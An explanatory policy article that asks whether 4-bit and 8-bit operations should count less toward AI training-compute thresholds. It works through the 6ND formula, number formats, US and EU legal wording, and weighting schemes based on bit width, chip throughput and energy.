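# Should low-precision operations count for less in AI compute thresholds?

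## What is a low-precision operation, and why does it matter how it is counted?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Governments set compute thresholds, and developers whose models exceed them face legal duties or closer scrutiny. A 2023 US executive order imposed reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵.

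The precision, or bit width, of an operation is the number of bits (0s or 1s) that each number in it occupies. A chip can multiply two 16-bit numbers or two 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit multiplication is less exact but faster and cheaper, and some developers now train large models partly with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Should a 4-bit operation still count as a full operation towards a threshold?

Equal counting treats every operation as one, whatever its precision. Precision-weighted counting multiplies each operation by a weight, so a 4-bit operation might count as a quarter of a 16-bit one. A more ambitious proposal replaces the raw count with effective compute, which is the compute that a fixed reference method would have needed for the same result. Choosing between these methods requires some knowledge of what chips do during training.

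### From one multiplication to a training run

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as a total number of operations, and they leave open whether those operations act on integers or on floating-point numbers (a binary form of scientific notation). NVIDIA's A100, an older AI chip, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Compute thresholds apply to the total for a training run, not to the speed of the chips.

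Nearly all of that total comes from matrix multiplication. A language model consists of layers, and most layers are large grids of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies the list by its grid.

Suppose a layer takes 4 numbers in and gives 3 out, so it has 4 × 3 = 12 weights. To get one output, the chip multiplies each of the 4 inputs by its own weight and adds each product to a running total, which takes 4 multiplications and 4 additions. Three outputs take 12 multiplications and 12 additions, which is 24 operations, or two per weight. This is the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction.

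Training then runs a backward pass through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, which takes two more matrix multiplications per layer. One calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue into the previous layer, and the other how the error depends on the layer's weights. Each takes another 24 operations. The tiny layer therefore needs 72 operations per token, or six for each of its 12 weights, with two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

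The same arithmetic holds for a whole model, which gives the standard estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. The European Commission (2025) applies it to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² operations. The forward pass uses about 2.5 × 10²² of these and the backward pass about 5 × 10²².

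The formula is an approximation. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, N should include only the parameters active for a given token. The formula also leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text, which is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a fuller calculation, a difference of about 6%.

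Notice that 6ND has no term for precision. A model of a given size that trains on a given number of tokens gets the same count at 32 bits as at 4. Precision enters only through the other common method, which starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, and Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models. The peak speed depends on the number format, so a developer who enters the 16-bit speed for a run that mostly used 4-bit numbers will report a total several times too low. The two methods normally differ by much less than this, and Erben and colleagues found an average gap of about 1.4 times across 23 estimates.

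### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number has three parts. One bit gives the sign. A few bits hold the exponent, which sets the power of two and so the rough size of the number. The remaining bits, the mantissa, hold its leading digits. More exponent bits widen the range of values a format can represent, and more mantissa bits reduce the gaps between those values.

BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. It covers the same range of exponents as the 32-bit format FP32, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out, but with far coarser steps. Engineers name smaller formats by their exponent and mantissa bits. E4M3 is an 8-bit format (FP8) with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and E2M1 is a 4-bit format (FP4) with 2 and 1.

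Four bits allow only 16 patterns, so E2M1 can express only these values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus their negatives. The lowest exponent setting covers 0 and 0.5. The other three settings stand for 1, 2 and 4, and each is multiplied by 1 or 1.5 depending on the single mantissa bit, which gives 1 and 1.5, 2 and 3, and 4 and 6.

The steps grow with the size of the number, from half a unit near 1 to two units between 4 and 6. An 8-bit integer (INT8), by contrast, has no exponent, and its values run from −128 to 127 in equal steps. Equal steps suit data of roughly uniform size, but the numbers inside a neural network vary a lot in size, which is one reason most training uses floating point.

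When a number falls between two values that a format can represent, the chip rounds it to one of them, and the difference is the rounding error. *End-to-End 4-Bit Training* (November 2026), from the US AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of 3.2 in a format whose nearest values are 3 and 4. The chip stores 3, with an error of −0.2. E2M1 is one such format. In BF16, the nearest value to 3.2 is 3.203125, so the error is about 0.003.

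One such error hardly matters, but they occur constantly during a training run. Errors that fall randomly up and down tend to average out over the many tokens in a batch, while errors that lean one way compound. Engineers therefore often use stochastic rounding when they compute weight updates. It rounds 3.2 to 3 with 80% probability and to 4 with 20% probability, so the average is still 3.2.

### Block scaling, and why a 4-bit number takes 4.5 bits

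E2M1's narrow range is a more basic problem than its coarse steps. Its largest value is 6 and its smallest positive value is 0.5, while the numbers in a training run can be thousands of times smaller. Block scaling works around this by giving each small group of numbers a shared scale factor, so that each number is represented as a 4-bit value times that factor.

The numbers 0.012, −0.03, 0.0051 and 0.06 would all round to zero if stored directly in E2M1. Dividing them by a shared scale of 0.01 gives 1.2, −3, 0.51 and 6, which round to 1, −3, 0.5 and 6. Multiplying by the scale then recovers 0.01, −0.03, 0.005 and 0.06, which are close to the originals. If the last number were 0.6 instead, the scale would have to rise to 0.1 to fit it, and the first three numbers would come back as 0, −0.05 and 0. Smaller blocks limit the damage from such outliers because fewer numbers share a scale with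 each one.

Darvish Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, tested the open standard for such formats, the MX family. In MXFP8 and MXFP4, 32 numbers share one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. This makes scaling simple but less exact. In the example, the nearest allowed scales to 0.01 are 1/128 and 1/64. With 1/128, the largest number scales to 7.68 and overflows the format. With 1/64, it scales to 3.84, and the format's top value, 6, is unused. The unused range hardly matters at 8 bits, because E4M3 covers about 18 doublings of size, as *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) explains. It matters more for E2M1, which covers fewer than four.

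NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, divides numbers into blocks of 16, each with an 8-bit scale that can take fractional values. A 32-bit scale applies to the whole grid of numbers and keeps the block scales in range.

The scales take up memory too, so the true cost of a number is a little more than the name of the format suggests. *MXCode* (2026) states the general rule: bits per element, plus bits per scale divided by block size. For whole blocks it works out like this:

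- NVFP4: (4 × 16 + 8) ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits
- MXFP8: (8 × 32 + 8) ÷ 32 = 8.25 bits

MXFP4 averages 4.25 bits per number because its blocks are larger. NVFP4's extra 32-bit scale adds almost nothing because a whole grid shares it. An NVFP4 number takes 28% of the space of a BF16 number, slightly more than the 25% that 4 bits alone would take.

### What runs at low precision and what doesn't

A "4-bit training run" does much of its work at higher precision, a practice developers call mixed precision. Even a single matrix multiplication mixes precisions. When an NVIDIA chip multiplies two NVFP4 matrices, it reads 4-bit inputs, multiplies them and sums the products within a block, applies the scales, and adds the results to a 32-bit running total. *CertiSum* (2026) notes that the MX standard specifies how to encode the inputs but leaves the precision of the running total to the chipmaker. So "4-bit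 operation" describes the inputs. Half of the operations in the 6ND count are additions, and some of these happen at much higher precision than 4 bits. Anyone who wants to weight operations by precision has to decide which of these precisions to use.

Sums need extra bits because a small number can be lost to rounding when it is added to a large one. In BF16, the next value above 1 is about 1.008. Suppose a weight equals 1 and a training update should add 0.001. The result, 1.001, rounds back to 1, so the weight is still 1 after a thousand such updates, which should have raised it to 2.

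The standard remedy comes from *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017). The computer keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight and applies the updates to that copy. Before each forward pass, it makes a low-precision copy for the matrix multiplications. In the paper's tests, a Mandarin speech model trained in 16-bit matched full 32-bit training with the master copy but lost 80% of its accuracy without it.

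The recipe has carried over to 4 bits, with more exceptions. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model whose large matrix multiplications mostly ran in NVFP4, in both the forward and the backward pass. The researchers ran 16% of the layers containing these multiplications in BF16, mostly at the end of the network, because training broke down when every such layer ran in 4 bits. The attention calculations, which relate each token to the others, stayed at 16 or 32 bits, as did the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. The master weights stayed in FP32, as did the optimizer state, which is the running statistics used to set each weight's next update.

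Some of these exceptions matter a great deal for accuracy but add very little to the operation count. Updating a master weight takes a few operations once per training step, while the matrix multiplications take six operations per weight for every token in that step, and a step can cover millions of tokens. But the sensitive layers do full-sized matrix multiplications, so keeping 16% of them in BF16 leaves a significant share of the operations at 16 bits.

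### Up to six times the operations from the same chips

Thinking Machines Lab lists the speeds of NVIDIA's GB300, the chip it trains on. One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second. The last column below gives the hardware formula's result for 10,000 of these chips running for 30 days at 40% utilisation.

| Format | Bits per number | GB300 peak speed | Operations in 30 days on 10,000 chips |
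|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 2.5 PFLOPS | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| MXFP8 | 8.25 | 5 PFLOPS | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 15 PFLOPS | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

Every row uses the same chips for the same month. If operations at every precision count equally, the NVFP4 run crosses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, while the BF16 run reaches about a quarter of that threshold.

The factor of six is specific to this chip. On the GB200, the previous version, NVIDIA's researchers report that NVFP4 is four times as fast as BF16. Bit width alone is also a poor guide to speed. For a rack of 72 GB300 chips, NVIDIA lists 720 quadrillion 8-bit floating-point operations per second, but only 24 quadrillion 8-bit integer operations. (These peak figures assume that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, so they are higher than the speeds in the table.) The thirtyfold difference comes from how NVIDIA designed the chip.

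The sixfold speedup over BF16 is also a maximum, and real runs stay well below it. For its model Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines Lab used NVFP4 only in the expert layers of the forward pass. These are the parts of a mixture-of-experts model that are active for only some tokens. The backward pass ran in MXFP8. The forward pass accounts for a third of the operations in the 6ND count, so at most a third ran at 4 bits. Even if the whole forward pass had run at 15 PFLOPS and the whole backward pass at 5, the average would have been about 6.4 PFLOPS, or 2.6 times the BF16 speed and 1.3 times the MXFP8 speed. The measured gain in pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, was only 8% over training entirely in MXFP8. Chips also spend time moving data and waiting for each other, and faster arithmetic doesn't directly shorten that time.

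### What the count might stand for

Regulators use training compute as an early and inexpensive way to find the few models that might do large-scale harm. Developers can estimate it before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. And because compute costs money, a high threshold mostly leaves small developers alone. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter to identify models that need a closer look, and choosing safety measures by evaluating those models directly.

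That case conflates at least three quantities: the number of operations done, the resources spent (chips, time, electricity and money), and the capability gained, meaning what the finished model can do. If every developer trains at the same precision on similar chips, operations and resources rise and fall together, and a regulator can use one number to stand for both. Capability also rises and falls with them, but less closely.

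When developers use low precision, a single count of operations may not track both the resources they use and the capability of their models. Suppose two developers each perform 10²⁶ operations on GB300 chips at 40% utilisation, one entirely in BF16 and the other, as an idealised case, entirely in NVFP4. The BF16 developer needs about 28 million chip-hours and the NVFP4 developer fewer than 5 million, a sixfold difference in resources for the same number of operations. Whether their models are equally capable depends on how much accuracy is lost to the cruder arithmetic. For the older step from 32 to 16 bits, Erben and colleagues report that the higher precision helps only marginally at the same number of operations. If that holds at 4 bits too, counting all operations equally would track capability quite well but badly misstate resources, while weighting them by chip speed would do the reverse.

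Capability is also the hardest of these quantities to measure. One candidate measure is loss, a model's average error in predicting text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool, but pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Many factors besides precision also affect how much capability an operation yields. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

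Which of these should a compute threshold track, and does counting a 4-bit operation as a full operation make the total a better or worse measure of it?

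## What do existing laws and official guidance say about precision?

US and EU laws set their main compute thresholds as a number of operations, without mentioning how many bits each one uses. In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission asked developers to count every operation equally regardless of precision, but it gave no reason. An industry body and a group of outside experts have recommended the same and given reasons, but they cited no experiments.

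### "Integer or floating-point operations" in the United States

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" (Federal Register, 2023). The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

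Under a separate hardware threshold, companies had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ "integer or floating-point operations per second". The order did not specify a number format for this maximum, although a chip's top speed depends on the format.

The order defined a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which computers typically represent as an integer "of fixed precision" scaled by an exponent. It defined an integer operation as one "involving only integers". Neither definition set a minimum number of bits. The 4-bit format E2M1 has a fixed precision and an exponent, so multiplying two E2M1 numbers is one floating-point operation, just as multiplying two 32-bit numbers is. The natural reading of the order was therefore that operations counted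 equally at any precision, although no clause stated this as a rule.

An "assignment" stores a value, so a literal count would include every conversion of a number from 32 bits to 4. Standard estimates such as 6ND leave these conversions out, but this makes little difference to the total because a chip typically converts a number once and then uses it in thousands of multiplications.

The figures in the order were temporary. It instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, so the department could have introduced a weight for precision without a new order. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, according to the legal overview *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

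California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the order's wording, though the order itself is no longer in force. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Like the order, SB 53 has no rule on precision. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the broader term "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law.

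The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act also had a cost test, which required the training compute to cost more than $100 million. So did SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Combining a cost test with an operation count favours low-precision training, perhaps unintentionally, because each operation costs less at lower precision. For example, at 40% utilisation and an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations on GB300 chips would cost about $111 million in BF16. Entirely in NVFP4, at the chip's full sixfold speedup, the same number of operations would cost about $19 million, so the run would fall below the cost threshold.

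### The EU counts floating-point operations only

The EU's wording is narrower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training computation, "measured in floating point operations", is greater than 10²⁵, with no mention of integer operations (*Article 51*, AI Act Service Desk, consolidated text of 27 July 2026). *Article 3* defines a floating-point operation in the same words as the US order but doesn't define an integer operation. The July 2026 amendments changed Article 3's entries on safety components and smaller companies, but not its definition of a floating-point operation.

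On a literal reading, multiplying two integers doesn't count towards the EU threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and does 80% of them in INT8. The US wording would count all 3 × 10²⁵, but the literal EU count would be 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. If the developer used FP8 instead of INT8, the EU count would be 3 × 10²⁵, which is three times the threshold.

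The act's definition leaves it unclear whether some operations count. Integer formats for AI often use scale factors too. In MXINT8, the integer member of the MX family, each value is an integer of fixed precision multiplied by a shared power of two, which is very close to the act's description of a floating-point number. A regulator could therefore argue that MXINT8 operations count. The developer could reply that nearly all of the operations involve only integers, because the chip multiplies the integers first and applies the scale afterwards.

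This gap matters less because the threshold is only one way to classify a model as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model this way when evaluations show high-impact capabilities, or by its own decision. *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists what the Commission must consider for such a decision. One criterion is the amount of training computation, which the Commission can measure in floating-point operations or estimate from other figures, including the cost, length and energy use of the training. A large INT8 run would still use a lot of electricity, which the Commission could consider. Recital 111, which explains the threshold, describes the operation count as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

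These other routes are slower, however. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but if the model stays below it, the Commission may have to find the model and build a case.

A developer using GB300 chips would also lose money by switching to integer operations to use the gap. A rack of these chips runs 8-bit integer operations at about a thirtieth of the speed of 8-bit floating-point ones, so the extra chip time would cost far more than the switch could plausibly save in compliance costs. Another chipmaker could design for faster integer arithmetic, though. Adding "integer or" to Article 51(2), with a matching definition in Article 3, would close the gap whether or not low-precision operations count for less.

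### The Commission's equal-counting rule

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the obligations began to apply. In an annex on estimating training compute, the Commission wrote that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision", whichever estimation method a developer uses. "All operations" might include integer operations, but the rest of the sentence is about floating-point precision, and the annex never mentions integer arithmetic.

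The Commission gave no argument or evidence for the rule, though it may not have needed any. The act counts floating-point operations, and a 4-bit floating-point operation is still a floating-point operation. If it counted as a quarter of one, the total would no longer be a number of floating-point operations, so a discount would fit poorly with the text that the guidelines are meant to interpret. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the act means.

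Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", and low-precision arithmetic is a clear example of the latter. This power covers the thresholds and the supporting benchmarks and indicators, but not the definition in Article 3. It would therefore probably be easier for the Commission to change the 10²⁵ figure for everyone than to discount 4-bit operations.

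The hardware formula still needs the peak speed for the right format. The guidelines explain how to average the peak speeds of different types of chip, but not how to handle one chip that runs at several precisions. In one worked example, a language model took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission used the chip's 16-bit peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, which gives about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. If that run had used FP8, which is about twice as fast, the same hours and utilisation would have given 1.3 × 10²⁴.

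In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues say more explicitly that the hardware estimate should use the peak speed for the precision in each phase of training. They also recommend that developers report estimates from both methods. This would expose a wrong peak speed, because entering the 16-bit speed for an FP8 run would make the two estimates differ by a factor of two. The Commission lets developers choose a single method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Using the wrong format's speed would usually put the estimate well outside that margin.

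The rule also covers some operations outside the training run. If a developer trains on synthetic data that isn't public, the Commission wants the total to include the computation that generated it. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. Developers often run finished models at lower precision than they trained them, to save money. The total for a model trained entirely in BF16 could therefore include many 8-bit or 4-bit operations from generating data, and under the guidelines each counts in full.

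Precision could also matter for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the guidelines, such a company counts as the provider of a new model if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose the original took 6 × 10²⁴ operations in BF16 and the modification took 2.4 × 10²⁴ in FP4. If all operations count equally, the modification used 40% of the original's compute, and the company takes on a provider's duties. If a 4-bit operation counted as a quarter of a 16-bit one, the figure would be 10% and the company would not have those duties.

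The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), so providers that miscount compute now risk enforcement action. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The act presumes that a model above the compute threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it shouldn't count as doing so. A developer who believed that 4-bit training had produced a weaker model could support that argument with test results. This seems a better way to account for precision than adjusting the operation count, because the Commission could look at what the particular model can do and wouldn't need a general rule for converting 4-bit operations into 16-bit ones.

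### Two recommendations and their evidence

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, which Erben and colleagues date to 2024, is the earlier of the two recommendations. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The brief recommends counting all numerical operations equally, whether integer or floating-point, because "the primary driver of capabilities is the total number of operations". It acknowledges that the underlying workload may differ with precision, which means the Forum accepts a worse measure of resources to track capability.

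The brief relies on "expert consensus" and cites no experiment. Its example formats are FP16 and FP8. Its argument also has a gap, because the number of operations could be the main driver of capability even if precision mattered too. Training compute varies between models by factors of thousands, so even if a 4-bit operation were worth only half as much as a 16-bit one, the number of operations would still explain most of the differences in capability. But near a threshold, a factor of two could decide whether the law applies.

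To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. The Forum also recommends leaving these repeated operations out of the count because they don't make the model more capable. By the same logic, 4-bit operations should count for less if experiments showed that they added much less capability than 16-bit ones. The Forum's case for counting operations equally at every precision therefore depends on how much capability low-precision operations add, which experiments can test.

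The Forum's recommendation to count operations equally is hard to dismiss as self-serving, because equal counting brings more training runs by the companies behind the Forum over a threshold than a discount for low precision would. But it placed little extra burden on those companies in 2024, when 16-bit training was still the norm.

The second recommendation comes from the Joint Research Centre study, written by outside experts Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla. According to a notice in the study, its content is their opinion and not the Commission's position. They too would count all operations equally, and they list FP32, FP16 and FP8 as examples. They argue that differences in precision produce "only marginal capability differences" between models with the same operation count.

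This claim is stronger than the Forum's, and equal counting depends on it, but the study cites nothing to support it. The main text compares only FP32 with FP16. The annex extends the conclusion to FP8 without further evidence, although elsewhere the study describes FP8 training only as "showing promise". The study doesn't discuss 4-bit training, and for 1-bit models it suggests a formula that would greatly reduce the count. A developer who now trains in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, is working two halvings of precision below FP16, the lower of the two precisions compared in the main text.

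The agreement between the Forum, the study and the Commission should count for less than three independent endorsements. Erben and colleagues state that their annex builds on the Forum's guidance. Their study came from a pool of 15 experts assembled by the Joint Research Centre, and the same pool gave input on the Commission's guidelines before publication. The Commission gave no reasons, so we can't tell from its text whether it relied on the experts' claim about capability, the wording of the act, or the convenience of counting all operations equally, whatever their precision.

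US export controls rate a chip by its peak operations per second times the number of bits per operation, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. They do not apply this rating to training runs.

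## What weights could a discount use?

Precision-weighted counting needs a weight for each number format. The weighted total is then

C_w = Σ w(b) × n(b)

In this formula, n(b) is the number of operations with b-bit inputs, w(b) is their weight, and Σ sums over the formats in the run. If a run has 6 × 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits and 4 × 10²⁵ at 4 bits, with weights of 1 and 0.25, the weighted total is 7 × 10²⁵. Under equal counting, every weight is 1.

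Only the ratios between the weights matter. If lawmakers doubled every weight and also doubled the threshold, the same runs would exceed it. They could therefore give any format a weight of 1, as long as they set the threshold to match. If they gave a 4-bit operation a weight of 1 and a 16-bit operation a weight of 4 but left the threshold at 10²⁶, a 16-bit run would cross it at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The rule would then be stricter for 16-bit runs, rather than more lenient for 4-bit runs. Below, a 16-bit operation has a weight of 1 unless stated otherwise.

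Weighting also requires more information than equal counting. Large runs mix formats, so the developer would have to report how many operations used each format, broken down by layer and by pass.

The harder problem is choosing w(b).

### Bit length

The simplest weight is proportional to bit width, w(b) = b/16. An 8-bit operation counts as 0.5 and a 4-bit operation as 0.25. Anyone can work this out from the name of the format, and the answer is the same for every chip.

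Weighting operations by bit width also used to match chip speed. Abdolrashidi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto-Optimal Quantized ResNet Is Mostly 4-bit*, list the A100's peak speeds as 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 bits, 1,248 trillion at 4 bits and 4,992 trillion at 1 bit. Speed times bit width, the rating that US export controls use, is 4,992 trillion in every case. For the newer GB300, it is 40,000 trillion at 16 and 8 bits but 60,000 trillion at 4 bits.

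Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, used a bit-length weight to look for the cheapest way to train a model. They replaced C = 6ND with

C = (6/16) × N × D × P

where P is the precision in bits. At 16 bits this gives the usual 6ND, and at 4 bits it gives 1.5ND. They meant C as a cost, and they noted that halving the precision usually saves less than half the cost in practice because of overheads elsewhere in the system. They used a separate term for the effect of precision on the model's loss. Bit length gives no reason to think that a 4-bit operation adds a quarter as much capability as a 16-bit one.

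The law would also have to specify whether to count scale factors. An NVFP4 number takes 4.5 bits if its share of the scale factor is included, which would raise its weight from 0.25 to 0.28. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number, the law would have to specify whether to use the smaller width, the larger or the average.

### Throughput

A throughput weight is the chip's 16-bit speed divided by its speed in the format used. On the GB300, this gives 0.5 for MXFP8 and 0.17 for NVFP4.

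The total then measures chip time. At peak speed, n(b) operations take n(b) ÷ speed(b) seconds. Multiplying that time by the 16-bit speed gives the number of 16-bit operations the chip could have done in that time, which equals the weighted count. This weight might therefore suit a regulator who wants a threshold to track resources.

However, a weight based on relative speed depends on the chip. Suppose two developers train identical models with 10²⁶ NVFP4 operations each. On GB200 chips, which run NVFP4 at four times the BF16 speed, the weighted total is 2.5 × 10²⁵. On the newer GB300 chips, which run it at about six times the BF16 speed, the total is only 1.7 × 10²⁵.

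The problem is clearer with integer formats. An INT8 operation would have a weight of 0.5 on the A100 but about 15 on the GB300, because the GB300 runs INT8 at about a thirtieth of its FP8 speed. NVIDIA would in effect set legal weights through its chip designs.

Regulators could avoid this by choosing one reference chip and publishing a fixed table of weights. But the table would become outdated as new chips came out, and the total would no longer measure chip time for developers using other chips. Peak speeds also appear to exaggerate the savings in real runs, since Thinking Machines Lab measured a speedup of only 8% from its partly 4-bit recipe. If regulators want to know how much chip time a run used, they could ask for chip-hours, which developers already need for the hardware formula.

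### Energy and circuit area

The energy needed for a multiplication falls faster than the bit width. To multiply two 4-bit whole numbers, a chip multiplies each bit of one by each bit of the other and adds up the resulting 4 × 4 = 16 one-bit products. Two 8-bit numbers give 64 products and two 16-bit numbers give 256. More products require more circuitry, which takes up more area and uses more energy.

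Research on quantization, the practice of converting a model's numbers to fewer bits, offers one way to set the weights. *PokeBNN* (Zhang, Lew and Zhang, 2021) defines a measure called arithmetic computation effort, which multiplies the bit widths of each operation's two inputs and adds up the results. Relative to a 16-bit operation, an 8-bit operation counts as 64/256, or 0.25, and a 4-bit operation as 16/256, or about 0.06. The inputs can also have different widths, so multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number counts as 32/256, or 0.125.

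To multiply floating-point numbers, chips multiply only the leading digits and add the exponents, but the ratios happen to be the same. Counting the first digit, which the formats leave implicit, BF16 has 8 binary digits to multiply, E4M3 has 4 and E2M1 has 2, so a multiplication takes 64, 16 and 4 one-bit products.

Published energy figures support the measure fairly well at 8 bits. Zhang and colleagues reproduce figures for chips made with a 7-nanometre process, where one multiplication and one addition together take 77 femtojoules in INT8 and 320 in BF16, a ratio of 0.24. But the same operations take 500 femtojoules in FP16, which has more mantissa bits than BF16. A weight based only on bit width would treat these two 16-bit formats alike, although FP16 uses over 50% more energy. The paper's table has no energy figures for 4-bit arithmetic, so the 4-bit weight of 0.06 is an extrapolation.

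The measure also covers only part of the work. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) separates the work of multiplying, which grows with the product of the two bit widths, from the work of adding to a running total, which grows with the width of that total. In 4-bit training the running total usually stays at 32 bits, so the work of adding to it doesn't fall.

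How much does this matter? *End-to-end codesign of Hessian-aware quantized neural networks for FPGAs and ASICs* (2023) gives a formula that includes some of the cost of addition. For a layer with n inputs and no weights set to zero, each weight needs about

b² + 2b + log₂(n)

bit operations when both inputs have b bits. With 4,096 inputs, that is 300 at 16 bits, 92 at 8 bits and 36 at 4 bits. The 8-bit weight becomes 0.31 instead of 0.25, and the 4-bit weight becomes 0.12, nearly double the simple measure's 0.06.

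Other demands on the hardware narrow the gap further. *PikeLPN* (2024) points out that the simple measure omits elementwise operations, such as those in normalisation layers, which can account for most of the resources a low-precision model uses. According to Abdolrashidi and colleagues, halving the number of bits at least halves the energy used by every part of the hardware, including memory, but only multiplication clearly saves more than half. In 2021 they knew of no chip whose overall resource use fell with the square of the bit width. *Differentiable Joint Pruning and Quantization for Hardware Efficiency* (2020) acknowledges that such simple measures assume optimal computation "in an ideal world".

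An energy weight for 4-bit operations could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.25, depending on which parts of the chip it covers. The lower figures reflect the energy use of an idealised multiplier better than that of a data centre.

### How 6ND became 0.16ND

Erben and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre contains a much larger discount, which is easy to mistake for a count of operations. It concerns BitNet, a type of language model that Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduced. Each weight in BitNet's main layers is a single bit that stands for +1 or −1, and each input to those layers has 8 bits.

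Erben and colleagues suggest that the formula for a model like BitNet could fall from 6ND to as little as 0.16ND. They use energy estimates for a model with 30 billion parameters on a 7-nanometre chip. The arithmetic takes 7.66 units of energy in a 16-bit model and 0.20 in BitNet, a ratio of 38.3. Dividing 6 by 38.3 gives 0.16.

This weight is based on energy. The bit-width product gives a similar answer, because multiplying a 1-bit number by an 8-bit number counts as 8/256 of a 16-bit multiplication, which would turn 6ND into 0.19ND. The number of operations falls much less. Multiplying by +1 or −1 only keeps or flips a sign, so a chip designed for BitNet could skip nearly all the multiplications in the forward pass, but it would still have to do the additions. That would cut the forward pass from 2ND to about ND and the total from 6ND to about 5ND. Similar savings in the part of the backward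 pass that multiplies by the 1-bit weights could cut the total to about 4ND.

The energy estimates also leave out most of training. Wang and colleagues calculated them for a finished model processing 512 tokens, which takes only a forward pass. During training, BitNet keeps its gradients (the backward pass's estimates of how each weight should change) in high precision. Even if an energy weight were appropriate, dividing only the forward pass by 38.3 would give 0.05ND + 4ND, or about 4.05ND, which is 25 times the 0.16ND from dividing both passes.

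The ratio isn't stable either. Wang and colleagues' figures give 28 for a model with 6.7 billion parameters on the same 7-nanometre process, and about 32 for the 30-billion-parameter model on an older 45-nanometre process. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) reports a 71.4-fold saving for a later version of BitNet, which would reduce the formula to 0.08ND. The saving is larger even though each weight in the later version can be −1, 0 or +1, and so holds more information than a weight in the earlier one.

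These differences can decide whether the law applies. Take a hypothetical 1-bit model with 300 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens. The usual formula gives 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than five times the EU threshold. With 0.16ND, the figure is 1.4 × 10²⁴, about a seventh of the threshold.

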